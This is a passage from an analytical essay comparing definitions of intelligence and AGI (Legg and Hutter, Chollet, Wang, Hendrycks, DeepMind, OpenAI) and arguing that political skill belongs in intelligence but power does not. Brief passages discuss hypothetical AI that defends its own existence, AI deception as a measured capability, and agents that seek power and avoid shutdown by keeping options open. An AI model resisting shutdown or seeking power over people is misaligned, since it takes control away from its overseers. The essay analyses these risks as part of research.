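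Dropping the weights doesn't avoid the problem. Without them, we could call one agent more intelligent than another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. We couldn't rank A and B this way, because each does better than the other in some environment. Leike and Hutter prove that when we include all computable environments, we can't rank any two agents this way, because for any two different policies there is an environment that rewards one and punishes the other. The computer scientist Pei Wang makes a related point in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that we may be able to say some agents are more intelligent than others without being able to give every agent a number.

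### Why should simple environments count for more?

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an IQ test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A complicated formula also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but we would not think someone clever for choosing it. The weighting ensures that agents who prefer simple explanations do better on average.

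In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski reject this reasoning. They object that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it very differently. They also know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. Simple and complex things exist side by side, as when individual people form families, firms and nations. They accept that simplicity can be useful for comparing algorithms, but this does not show that the world is simple.

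The charge of vagueness is a fairly weak objection to Legg and Hutter's definition, because program length is exact once we have chosen a reference machine, although that choice remains open. The second objection is stronger. We can't give infinitely many environments the same weight and get a finite total, so some have to count for more than others, but they don't have to be the ones with the shortest programs. If we want to know how an agent would do in a world with governments and armies, it seems odd to judge it by its performance in the simplest environments.

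Dominitz and Manski also describe a limit on what intelligence can achieve. Some questions don't get easier with more data of the same kind. For example, a doctor who gives a patient one treatment can never observe how that patient would have responded to another. A trial with more patients doesn't remove this gap, so any conclusion has to rest partly on assumptions or on a different kind of data. A more intelligent agent might find better data or choose more sensible assumptions, but it could not work out the missing fact by reasoning alone.

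### Chollet's definition: learning efficiently

Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent does. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that this is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can increase a system's skill as much as they like by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must have learned to do so, and we can infer from this that they are intelligent. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its skill may reflect the intelligence of its programmers.

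François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen set of tasks. Priors are the part of the solution that the system already has at the start. Experience is the new and relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the part of the solution that the system can't get from its starting knowledge and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training. Chollet expresses all three as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task, so his definition uses the same notion of program length as Legg and Hutter's.

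Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.8 at a war game with a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. The first has priors of 0.2 and needs experience of 0.3, so it scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8. The second has priors of 0.4 and learns more slowly, needing experience of 1.2, so it scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.4 + 1.2) = 0.25. The first system is more than three times as intelligent on this definition, although both are equally good at the war game.

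Chollet's definition therefore separates intelligence from power more sharply than Legg and Hutter's. A machine built with the ability to run a military campaign would score close to zero on that task, because it would have had almost nothing to work out for itself, yet it could still be dangerous to an opponent.

Chollet's definition also requires someone to choose the tasks and decide how much each is worth, and he says openly that these values are subjective. If we give conquest a value of zero, skill at it doesn't count toward a system's intelligence. Chollet presents the definition as a guide for research and doesn't claim it is the only correct one.

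To put the idea into practice, Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the test-taker works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy on these puzzles differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, which supports Chollet's view that a score alone leaves out a great deal. But the paper measures efficiency by running cost, whereas Chollet's formula counts only information. He mentions computing power, time and energy as optional additions.

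*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but questions whether it captures the whole everyday idea. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Broadening the test's tasks could fix this without changing the definition.

### Wang's definition and the argument over resources

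*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources." By this definition, an intelligent system has to adapt without knowing everything relevant or having the time or computing power to consider every possibility. Wang points out that people don't usually think it intelligent to solve a problem by trying every possible answer, even when this works perfectly.

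AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible under Legg and Hutter's definition, but it would not count as intelligent at all under Wang's, because it has unlimited computing power.

Legg and Hutter considered an earlier version of Wang's definition and similar ones by other researchers, and they call the requirement that resources be limited "either superfluous, or wrong." If every real system has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to say so. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be strange to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because their resources were no longer scarce. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. They would even accept as intelligent a machine that looked up all its answers in an impossibly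 large table, if it performed well enough.

They do think efficiency is important, but they treat it as a separate quantity, how much intelligence a system gets out of its computing power. Their measure already gives some credit for learning quickly from data.

The fact that all real systems have limits doesn't make limits superfluous. Some systems have much tighter limits than others, so taking these into account could change which of two systems ranks as more intelligent. The rat is a better argument, because it suggests that we don't normally make such allowances. But it concerns only the resources an agent thinks with, so it doesn't settle whether to divide what a ruler achieves by his soldiers and money.

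Some critics think Wang's definition gives too little credit for results. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role, because it plays such a role when we call animals or human experts intelligent. This would bring Wang's definition somewhat closer to Legg and Hutter's.

The choice of definition also affects what "superintelligence" could mean. Wang argues that if intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, machines may well surpass us, since their set keeps growing and ours stays about the same. But if intelligence consists of following certain principles of thought, a machine that followed them might be more powerful than us at some problems without having a higher kind of intelligence that we could not comprehend. Wang may be right about the word, but people can understand the principles behind a machine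 and still be beaten by it, as chess players are by chess programs.

### A recent comparison

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six definitions, based on IQ tests, solving complex problems, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently and predicting the future. Chen judges them by four criteria that Wang adapted from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: a good definition should be close to ordinary usage, exact, useful for research and simple. Carnap thought such a definition could be more or less satisfactory but not strictly right or wrong.

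Chen argues that existing definitions are too centred on humans and hard to use for comparing people with machines, and warns against relying on words such as "broad" and "complex", which readers can interpret as they like. The phrase "a wide range of environments" has the same weakness. Legg and Hutter's equation makes the phrase exact, but only after someone has chosen a reference machine.

Of the six, Chen prefers the ability to predict, but finds that it doesn't adequately explain how predictions lead to action or benefit. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. The second part could bring power back into the definition, because a general can do much more about a coup than a prisoner who foresees it just as accurately. Unless we compare the two from the same starting position, as Legg and Hutter's framework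 requires, we count the general's troops as part of his intelligence.

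## What do current definitions of artificial general intelligence count?

Legg and Hutter's equation and Chollet's formula both require someone to choose what counts, by picking a reference machine or a list of tasks. Most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) base this choice on what people do, but they differ on which people and which activities to include.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and could take over almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined the term again in 2001 for the title of a book.

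People now use the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) without saying what they mean. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

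### A well-educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." They took ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy, adapted human tests for them, and made each ability worth 10% of the total score. An AI that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
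|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics but could not reliably recall a user's name from the day before. These scores are a poor guide to current systems. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, but Hendrycks and colleagues' web page for the project still listed only these two in August 2026.

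Planning and theory of mind (working out what other people think) both count as parts of reasoning. A sample planning question asks for a 14-day trip to three cities with few direct flights, and a theory-of-mind question asks whether a shopper would know that the crisps in a sealed can are mouldy. Planning is worth 1% of the total score and theory of mind 2%, so an AI could score 97% without being able to do either. Someone trying to rule others would need both far more than their combined 3% share reflects.

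Hendrycks and colleagues say that their tests cover interpersonal skill in several places, such as empathy under common sense and recognising facial expressions under visual processing. But these are ways of understanding people, and none of the ten abilities requires an AI to change anyone's mind.

The definition also leaves out physical skill, because the researchers want to measure the mind rather than the body it controls. McCarthy similarly counted only the computational part of achieving goals as intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* lists several other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. One is "self-sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence. Another is "cyberwarfare AI", which can plan and carry out complex attacks on power grids or financial systems.

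On these definitions, a system might count as an AGI without being able to earn any money or stop anyone from switching it off, and a system that could do both might still fail many of the tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the AGI definition excludes acting autonomously but does not specify whether succeeding when prompted is enough.

### Can strengths make up for weaknesses?

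The total score is a plain average, so a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that a system could then appear general while failing completely at something essential.

The geometric and harmonic means give a system a lower score than the ordinary average does when its abilities are uneven. If a system scores 0.9 on one ability and 0.1 on another, its ordinary average is 0.5. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two scores multiplied together, is 0.3. The harmonic mean, which is 2 divided by the sum of 1/0.9 and 1/0.1, is 0.18. A system that scores 0.5 on both abilities gets 0.5 by all three methods.

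All three belong to one family of averages:

M(p) = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p)

Here s stands for each score, and p sets how much a strength can make up for a weakness. M(p) is the ordinary average when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Fourati averages M(p) over all p from −1 to 1. By this measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%.

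The principle seems right, but the exact figures don't deserve much weight. A single score of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one in a million, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing its zero for long-term memory with 1% instead would give about 39%. Fourati also argues that 24% is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a later version of Chollet's puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. But GPT-5's scores vary widely between tests, so agreement with one of them is weak support.

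Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of the point. They say an AI with a total score of 90% but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

A politician with amnesia would soon lose office, so gaps like this could limit an AI's power as well as its generality. But they limit its power only where the missing ability is needed. An AI superb at breaking into computers might do enormous damage despite a very low score on Fourati's measure.

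### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind has published two AGI frameworks. The first, *Levels of AGI* (2023), requires an AGI to perform a wide range of tasks at least as well as humans. It sorts systems into levels instead of setting a single threshold. The "wide range of tasks" could include or exclude persuasion.

The second framework, by Burnell and colleagues, is much more specific. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring your own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds problem solving and social cognition, which combine the basic faculties.

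The researchers propose giving the same tests to an AI and to a large, representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. For each faculty, they would report what percentage of these people the AI outperforms. They would not add up the results, so a strength in one faculty could not hide a weakness in another. They set no pass mark for AGI.

An AI that beats the median person on all ten faculties would be more impressive than it sounds, because most adults would fall short on at least one. If people's scores on the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten. The real share would be higher because mental abilities correlate.

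The framework by Burnell and colleagues is the clearest case of an AGI framework that treats influence over people as part of general intelligence. Under social cognition, it includes theory of mind, the reading of social cues, and four skills that involve acting on other people: cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion. Burnell and colleagues include deception and persuasion while noting that both could be harmful depending on the context.

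Influence is not the same as domination in Pettit's sense. A skilled liar has one of the means of dominating people, but he doesn't dominate those who can catch and punish him.

The framework also separates propensities from abilities. Separate tests would be needed to measure how willing a system is to take risks or how well its values match ours. A high score for deception would therefore show that an AI can mislead people but not that it tends to.

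Good tests of these social skills were scarce when the framework appeared, although other researchers have measured how persuasive AI systems are. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing, including social cognition.

### Should an AI's tools count?

People rarely use a language model by itself. Developers give it instructions, tools such as web search, and software that manages its work, often called a harness. A tester has to decide whether to measure the model alone or the whole system.

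Burnell and colleagues would measure the whole system, including any built-in tools. They argue that developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together, and that a model stripped of its tools would not behave as it does in real use. They admit the odd consequence that, by the same logic, a person handed a calculator would become more intelligent.

Tools can also change what a test measures. If an AI looks up historical dates online, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. The researchers would give the human test-takers the same tools, which makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

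Whether a test measures a model or a system optimised around it can make a large difference to the score. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI in an unfamiliar environment, where it has to work out the goal and the rules without instructions. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test organisers' standard harness and 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one request to the next. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When will AGI really have arrived?"), takes the lower score as closer to the model's ability and the higher one as the ability of an optimised system.

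Hendrycks and colleagues are warier of such help. They describe "capability contortions", in which an AI uses one strength to cover for a weakness. For example, developers may have a model reread a huge amount of text each time because it can't store long-term memories. The researchers say this takes a lot of computing and fails on tasks that take weeks. That is a good reason not to call it memory, but in a contest with an opponent, only whether it worked would matter.

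This is a smaller version of the problem with Stalin. If web search counts towards an AI's intelligence, we need a reason not to count its bank account or its staff. Counting only what is built in is a sensible compromise, because built-in tools stay with the system wherever it is used, while Stalin would have lost his police if he had been sent back into exile. But some systems can already call on other AI systems for help. As developers build in more, tests of the whole system will increasingly measure its resources as well as its thinking.

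### OpenAI's economic definition

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." 吴 divides this into three conditions: the systems must cover a wide range of work, do it better than people, and do it largely on their own. The definition doesn't require consciousness or emotions.

Being very good at mathematics doesn't guarantee success by this standard. 吴 reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test closer to ordinary office work.

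Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object that definitions like OpenAI's reduce complicated social and scientific questions to economic measures. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that nobody could finish testing whether an AI meets such a definition, because the list of valuable tasks keeps growing. This second objection is a little too strict, since an employer can judge whether an AI does most of a job well without testing every possible task. Judging most of the economy this way would still be a huge undertaking.

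OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly defined AGI even more commercially, as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the iPhone has generated billions but is not generally intelligent. In September 2026 Brockman said the term was no longer tied to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept, according to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026).

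The charter's definition comes closer to describing power than a set of puzzles does, because it requires an AI to act on its own and do valuable work. But it is possible to do valuable work without controlling what it earns, as Trevithick found. An AI could do most of the world's work while its owners kept the money and decided what it did next.

### Are humans general at all?

LeCun thinks the idea of general intelligence is a mistake, and he called it "complete BS" on a podcast in December 2025. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reports his argument that we seem general to ourselves only because we can't imagine problems beyond us.

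LeCun developed the argument with Goldfeder and colleagues. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as moving around and dealing with one another. We are bad at many other things, but don't notice because we compare ourselves with other people. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, plays far worse than a good chess program. Some animals navigate by echoes far better than we can.

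Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argues that any real system has to specialise to some extent, but that a general one could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He believes the human brain comes close to this. He is also impressed that people invented chess at all, even if they play it imperfectly, since their brains evolved for hunting and gathering.

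Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, so even if the brain could learn anything in principle, it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Hassabis and his critics can both be right, because he is talking about what a brain could learn without limits and they are talking about what it can learn with them. We can't tell from either point how broad a real AI could be. Most possible problems interest no one, so failing at them matters very little. Within the range that people care about, human intelligence is broad enough to produce both physicists and politicians.

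The paper also argues that specialists will beat generalists, because a system that spreads limited resources over many tasks has less for each one. Its slogan is that we shouldn't use the same AI to fold proteins and laundry. Yet the researchers accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have something in common, and that a general system could keep up by developing specialised parts inside itself. The second concession makes the claim hard to test, since its defenders could say that any successful general system had specialised internally.

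They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns. This is close to Chollet's definition, but it doesn't use human performance as the standard.

Taken literally, "any task humans can do" includes winning elections, commanding armies and running a secret police force. The paper doesn't discuss these, and LeCun has long maintained that an intelligent machine need not want to dominate. But a system that met this definition could learn to rule more skillfully than any human ruler. It would be safe only if it didn't want to use those skills, or if people could stop it.

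### Superintelligence

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite, is similarly broad. It covers "virtually all domains of interest", which presumably include politics, negotiation and military strategy. Patel suggests that people picture a superintelligence as a superb scientist with no talent for politics, but that picture is narrower than Bostrom's definition.

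But "virtually all" leaves room for exceptions, so a system could fall short in one or two of these domains and still qualify. The definition also concerns cognitive performance, so a superintelligence could be a far better strategist than any general without having any soldiers. Whether it could get soldiers would depend on its situation as well as its intelligence.

### The definitions side by side

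None of these definitions mentions domination. In the table below, "named" means that the text mentions the ability or clearly measures it, and "implied" means that a broader phrase seems to cover it. The last column is about the ability to obtain resources in practice, not just knowing how. The table includes self-sustaining AI for contrast, although it is not a definition of intelligence.

| Definition | Reasoning | Social influence | Autonomy | Economic output | Control of resources |
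|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | Named | Only understanding people | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Ten faculties, Burnell and colleagues | Named | Named | Only planning and setting goals | Left to other tests | Not named |
| *Levels of AGI*, Google DeepMind | Implied | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| AGI, OpenAI's charter | Implied | Implied for some jobs | Named | Named | Not named |
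| Superintelligence, Bostrom | Named | Implied | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence, Goldfeder and colleagues | Implied | Implied | Not named | Implied | Implied, as something humans can do |
| Self-sustaining AI, Hendrycks and colleagues | Not named | Not named | Named | Not named | Named |

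## Should the capacity to dominate count as part of intelligence?

None of the main definitions of intelligence mentions domination, but Patel's questioner thought the broad one lets it in anyway. The argument runs like this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains.
2. Stalin had more of this ability than anyone else who ever lived.
3. So Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

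Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion, so at least one premise must be wrong. Patel gives up the definition, but the claim about Stalin is also doubtful because "ability" is ambiguous. Stalin's army and police added greatly to his ability if the word means what someone can do in their current position. But it could also mean what someone could do from any position we might put them in, and then the army added nothing, because it would not have come with him.

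Stalin could succeed across a wide range of domains without being skilled in each of them. He was no good at physics, for example, but he could order physicists to work for him. A reader commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, described wealth as a way of "outsourcing intelligence". You don't need to know how to design a phone if you can buy one that clever engineers designed.

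### Bacteria and billionaires

Legg and Hutter encountered a similar objection long before Patel's essay, when they looked at how researchers test animal intelligence. We can check an IQ test for children by seeing whether it predicts how well they do at school, but it isn't obvious what a test for animals should predict. Legg and Hutter remark that if we used survival or number of offspring, bacteria might turn out to be the most intelligent life on Earth.

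Bacteria succeed at one thing, and they do it by multiplying quickly rather than by working anything out. The example is therefore a good reason to consider success across many goals, as Legg and Hutter's own definition does. But the example doesn't help much with Stalin, who could achieve many goals.

In *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, Luke Muehlhauser writes that if Bill Gates gave him ten billion dollars, he would be much better able to achieve his goals in a wide range of environments, but he doubts that we would call him more intelligent. This is a better argument than the one about Stalin, because someone could still insist that Stalin was a genius, whereas the money changes what Muehlhauser can do without changing his mind's abilities.

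### Dividing by resources

Muehlhauser's remedy, which he took from Yudkowsky, is to divide what an agent achieves by the resources it uses.

For example, suppose X achieves 80% of its goals with an army and 10% without one, while Y achieves 60% with an army and 5% without one. We also have to put a number on the army, so suppose having it counts as 100 units of resources and not having it counts as 1.

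| | Goals achieved with an army | Goals achieved without one | Score after dividing, with an army | Score after dividing, without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 10% | 0.8 | 10 |
| Y | 60% | 5% | 0.6 | 5 |

Raw achievement ranks Y with an army far above X without one, even though X does better whenever the two have the same means. We wanted to correct this mistake by dividing achievement by means, but that makes X look 12.5 times as intelligent without an army as with one, although X's mind hasn't changed. Y without an army even scores about six times as high as X with one.

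A better guess at the army's value would not solve the problem, because no single value works for both X and Y. If the army counted as 8 units, X would score 10 in both situations, as we would want, but Y would score 7.5 with the army and 5 without it. For Y's score to stay the same, the army would have to count as 12 units.

Dividing results by resources is a mistake because it assumes that doubling the resources should double the results. Half an army may lose a war that the full army would have won, and a second ten billion dollars would probably help Muehlhauser less than the first.

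### Does it help to measure achievement in bits?

Yudkowsky had a more careful way to measure achievement than a percentage of goals. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he ranks all the possible outcomes by how much the agent wants them, and asks what share of them are at least as good as the one the agent got. The smaller the share, the more "optimization power" the agent showed:

bits = log₂(1 ÷ share of outcomes at least as good)

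An outcome in the best half is worth 1 bit, and one in the best 1/1,024 is worth 10 bits. Each extra bit means the agent hit a target half the size. Very good outcomes can be worth a huge number of bits. If you shuffled the letters of a book at random, you would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

Because the measure requires only a ranking, we can use it to compare agents who want completely different things, though we have to know what they want or infer it from what they do. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody could calculate the exact figure for most real problems.

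Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely ways for a country's politics to turn out. With an army, X gets its favourite outcome, worth 10 bits, and Y gets its fourth favourite, worth 8. Without an army, X gets its 256th favourite, worth 2 bits, and Y gets its 512th, worth 1. Y with an army still scores far higher than X without one, by 8 bits to 2.

So counting bits alone does not avoid the Stalin objection. A reader made this point at the time, saying it was unclear how optimization power differed from wealth and power. Yudkowsky answered that he did not equate intelligence with the number of bits in any one domain. He defines it in full as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and "efficient" brings back the division by resources. If having the army again counts as 100 units and not having it as 1, X now looks 20 times as intelligent without the army as with it.

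Bits can also be a poor guide to how much thought a task takes. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), a reader imagined having to produce ten million binary digits. If the digits must all be the same, only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. If they must play as a pleasant song, far more strings qualify, so success is worth fewer bits, yet writing the song seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because we see the pattern at once, and that someone guessing at random would find it harder than the song. This is a fair defence of bits as a measure of results, but by that measure an heir who inherits a throne may score highly without thinking at all.

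One improvement is to add a default to the comparison, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) does. The default can represent what would have happened if the agent had not acted. Suppose a king gets an outcome in the best 1/1,024 of all those possible, but his generals would have done at least as well half the time if he had not acted. Measured against the default, his contribution is 1 bit instead of 10. This excludes what the army would have done without him, but still includes what it lets him do once he gives an order.

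Yudkowsky soon conceded that dividing by resources is "not a very good measure". He still wanted to take resources into account, because otherwise natural selection would look as intelligent as human engineers. Evolution has produced extraordinary things, but it took 3.85 billion years, and he thinks engineers with that long and 10^44 experiments would have produced vastly better ones. So he settled for ranking minds by how well they do with the same resources.

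### Starting from the same position

Comparing agents from the same position works much better for X and Y. X ranks first with or without an army, and we never have to decide what an army is worth. This method also handles Muehlhauser's gift of ten billion dollars, because everyone else in the comparison would get the same amount.

However, this gives us an order rather than an amount. X achieves twice as much as Y without an army but only a third more with one, so we can't say how many times more intelligent X is. Sometimes we don't even get an order. Suppose Z achieves 90% of its goals with an army but only 2% without one, perhaps because Z is a brilliant commander who can't attract followers. Z ranks above X in the first position and below Y in the second. Yudkowsky accepts that he might have to settle for a ranking that leaves some pairs of minds unranked. Legg and Hutter's formula would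 rank all three agents, but only after someone had decided how much each position counts.

We also have to decide when the comparison starts. If we put a rival in Stalin's place in 1936, with the party and the police already under control, we learn nothing about how Stalin came to control them. If we start in 1916 instead, everything Stalin later gained counts towards the result, including what he gained by luck.

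The choice of date makes a large difference when resources build up over time. Suppose X and Y both start without an army and try each year to raise one. X's attempts succeed 10% of the time and Y's 5%. After ten years, X has about a 65% chance of having an army and Y about 40%. A small advantage in a weak position can therefore grow into a large difference in power. But this assumes they can keep trying after they fail, and people who attempt a coup and fail are often imprisoned or killed.

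### Counting only the thinking

McCarthy's phrase "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals" suggests another remedy. We could work out how much of someone's success came from thinking and count only that.

Suppose we want to know how much of the gap between X with an army (80%) and Y without one (5%) comes from X's better mind. If we first give Y an army, Y rises to 60%, and replacing Y's mind with X's adds another 20 points. Replacing the mind first adds only 5 points, and the army then adds 70. So the better mind accounts for either 20 points or 5, depending on the order of the changes. There may likewise be no single answer to how much of Stalin's power came from his mind, even for someone who knew every fact about his career.

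The economist Robin Hanson made a similar point when he criticised Yudkowsky's division. He recommended using a production function, which describes how output depends on several inputs together. We can then ask how much output changes when one input changes and the others stay the same. Yudkowsky replied that this also divides output by resources, only for small changes instead of totals. That is true, but Hanson's method doesn't assume a constant rate, which is the assumption that caused the trouble with X and the army.

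A better reply, from Yudkowsky, is that many inputs and outputs don't come in units. If someone draws on a thousand memories to write an essay, it isn't clear how much they have used or produced. Economists would normally use market prices, but these depend on the judgment of people in the market, so a society with stupid investors will have prices that measure value badly.

It can also be unclear what counts as thinking. Someone who overhears the password to an account holding a fortune has gained something mental, but we would call it knowledge or luck rather than intelligence.

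Even so, we can often tell intelligence apart from other causes of success. *The Futility of Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people use the word as if it explained something, and that we could replace "intelligence" with "magic" in many predictions about AI without losing any information. One reply compares the word to "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast rules out a head start. Saying that Robert E. Lee, the Confederate general, won his battles because he was intelligent rules out larger numbers, better technology and luck.

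Another reader asked how anyone could know this from a general's record. One in sixteen equally matched generals will win four even battles in a row by chance alone. The defender of the word put the chance that a general with that record is skilled at 93%, assuming skill and luck were equally likely explanations to begin with. If only one general in a hundred is good enough to win every even battle, the chance falls to about 14%. So even if the word has a clear meaning, it can be very hard to apply to a particular person.

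### Political skill belongs in the definition, but power does not

The example of General Lee also gives a good reason to keep domination out of the definition of intelligence. Saying that he won because he was intelligent is informative only if intelligence is different from winning. If intelligence included the capacity to dominate, saying that someone came to dominate others because they were intelligent would explain very little.

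Domination also depends on other people's position in a way that intelligence does not. When a country abolishes slavery and enforces the law, the masters lose the power to interfere with their former slaves at will, but they don't become less intelligent.

Political skill still belongs in the definition, because deciding whom to promote, whom to flatter and when to strike takes thought, just as chess does. Yudkowsky also wants a definition that gives credit for creative shortcuts. A chess program has to follow the rules, but in real life an opponent can snatch your queen off the board or shoot you. A definition that excluded every plan involving force would miss a lot of what makes an intelligent enemy dangerous. Intelligence should therefore include the skill of gaining and using power from a given position, as one skill among many, but not the power that comes with the position.

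### How to measure power separately

If power is not part of intelligence, we need another way to describe it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define it as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They picture an agent that moves between situations, or "states", and gets a reward in each one. Its goal determines which states bring the most reward. To find the power of a state, they imagine many possible goals, work out how well the best possible play would do for each goal from that state, and take the average:

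POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward an agent could expect to collect if it started in state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, which the formula subtracts because the agent had no control over it. γ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

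For example, suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end can only get the reward there, which is 0.5 on average, so the dead end has a power of 0.5. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there will choose the better one. The larger of two random numbers is 2/3 on average, so this agent's position has a power of about 0.67. With nine such states to choose from, the power is 0.9. Each additional option increases power by less than the one before.

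Legg and Hutter's formula uses almost the same quantity, the reward an agent can expect. They measure an agent's intelligence by adding up its results over many environments, while Turner and colleagues measure the power a situation gives by averaging over many goals. In the table about the army, we learn about intelligence by reading down a column, from X to Y, and about the power an army brings by reading along a row.

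The formula assumes the best possible play, so it assigns a fool and a genius in the same office the same power. This helps separate power from intelligence, but it exaggerates what most people could do with an army. Turner and colleagues relax the assumption in an appendix.

The result also depends on which goals we include. If we considered only goals that reward staying in the dead end, the dead end would have the most power. Legg and Hutter's measure has a similar problem, since the choice of reference machine can decide which agents count as intelligent. Turner and colleagues deal with the dependence on goals by proving results about most goals instead of all of them. For instance, in many environments where something could shut the agent down, keeping options open is best for most goals.

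Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, measures power by the range of "lotteries" an agent can bring about. A lottery here is a set of chances, such as 70% war and 30% peace. Tarsney gives four versions of the idea:

- **Inclusion.** One position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. Being alive usually gives more power than being dead, because a living agent could always choose to do nothing.
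- **Interiority.** The better position extends the range in every direction, so it helps with any goal at all. Money comes close to doing this.
- **Permuted inclusion.** This is like inclusion, but it doesn't matter which outcomes the agent controls. If I can decide who wins the football and you can decide who wins the cricket, we have equal power.
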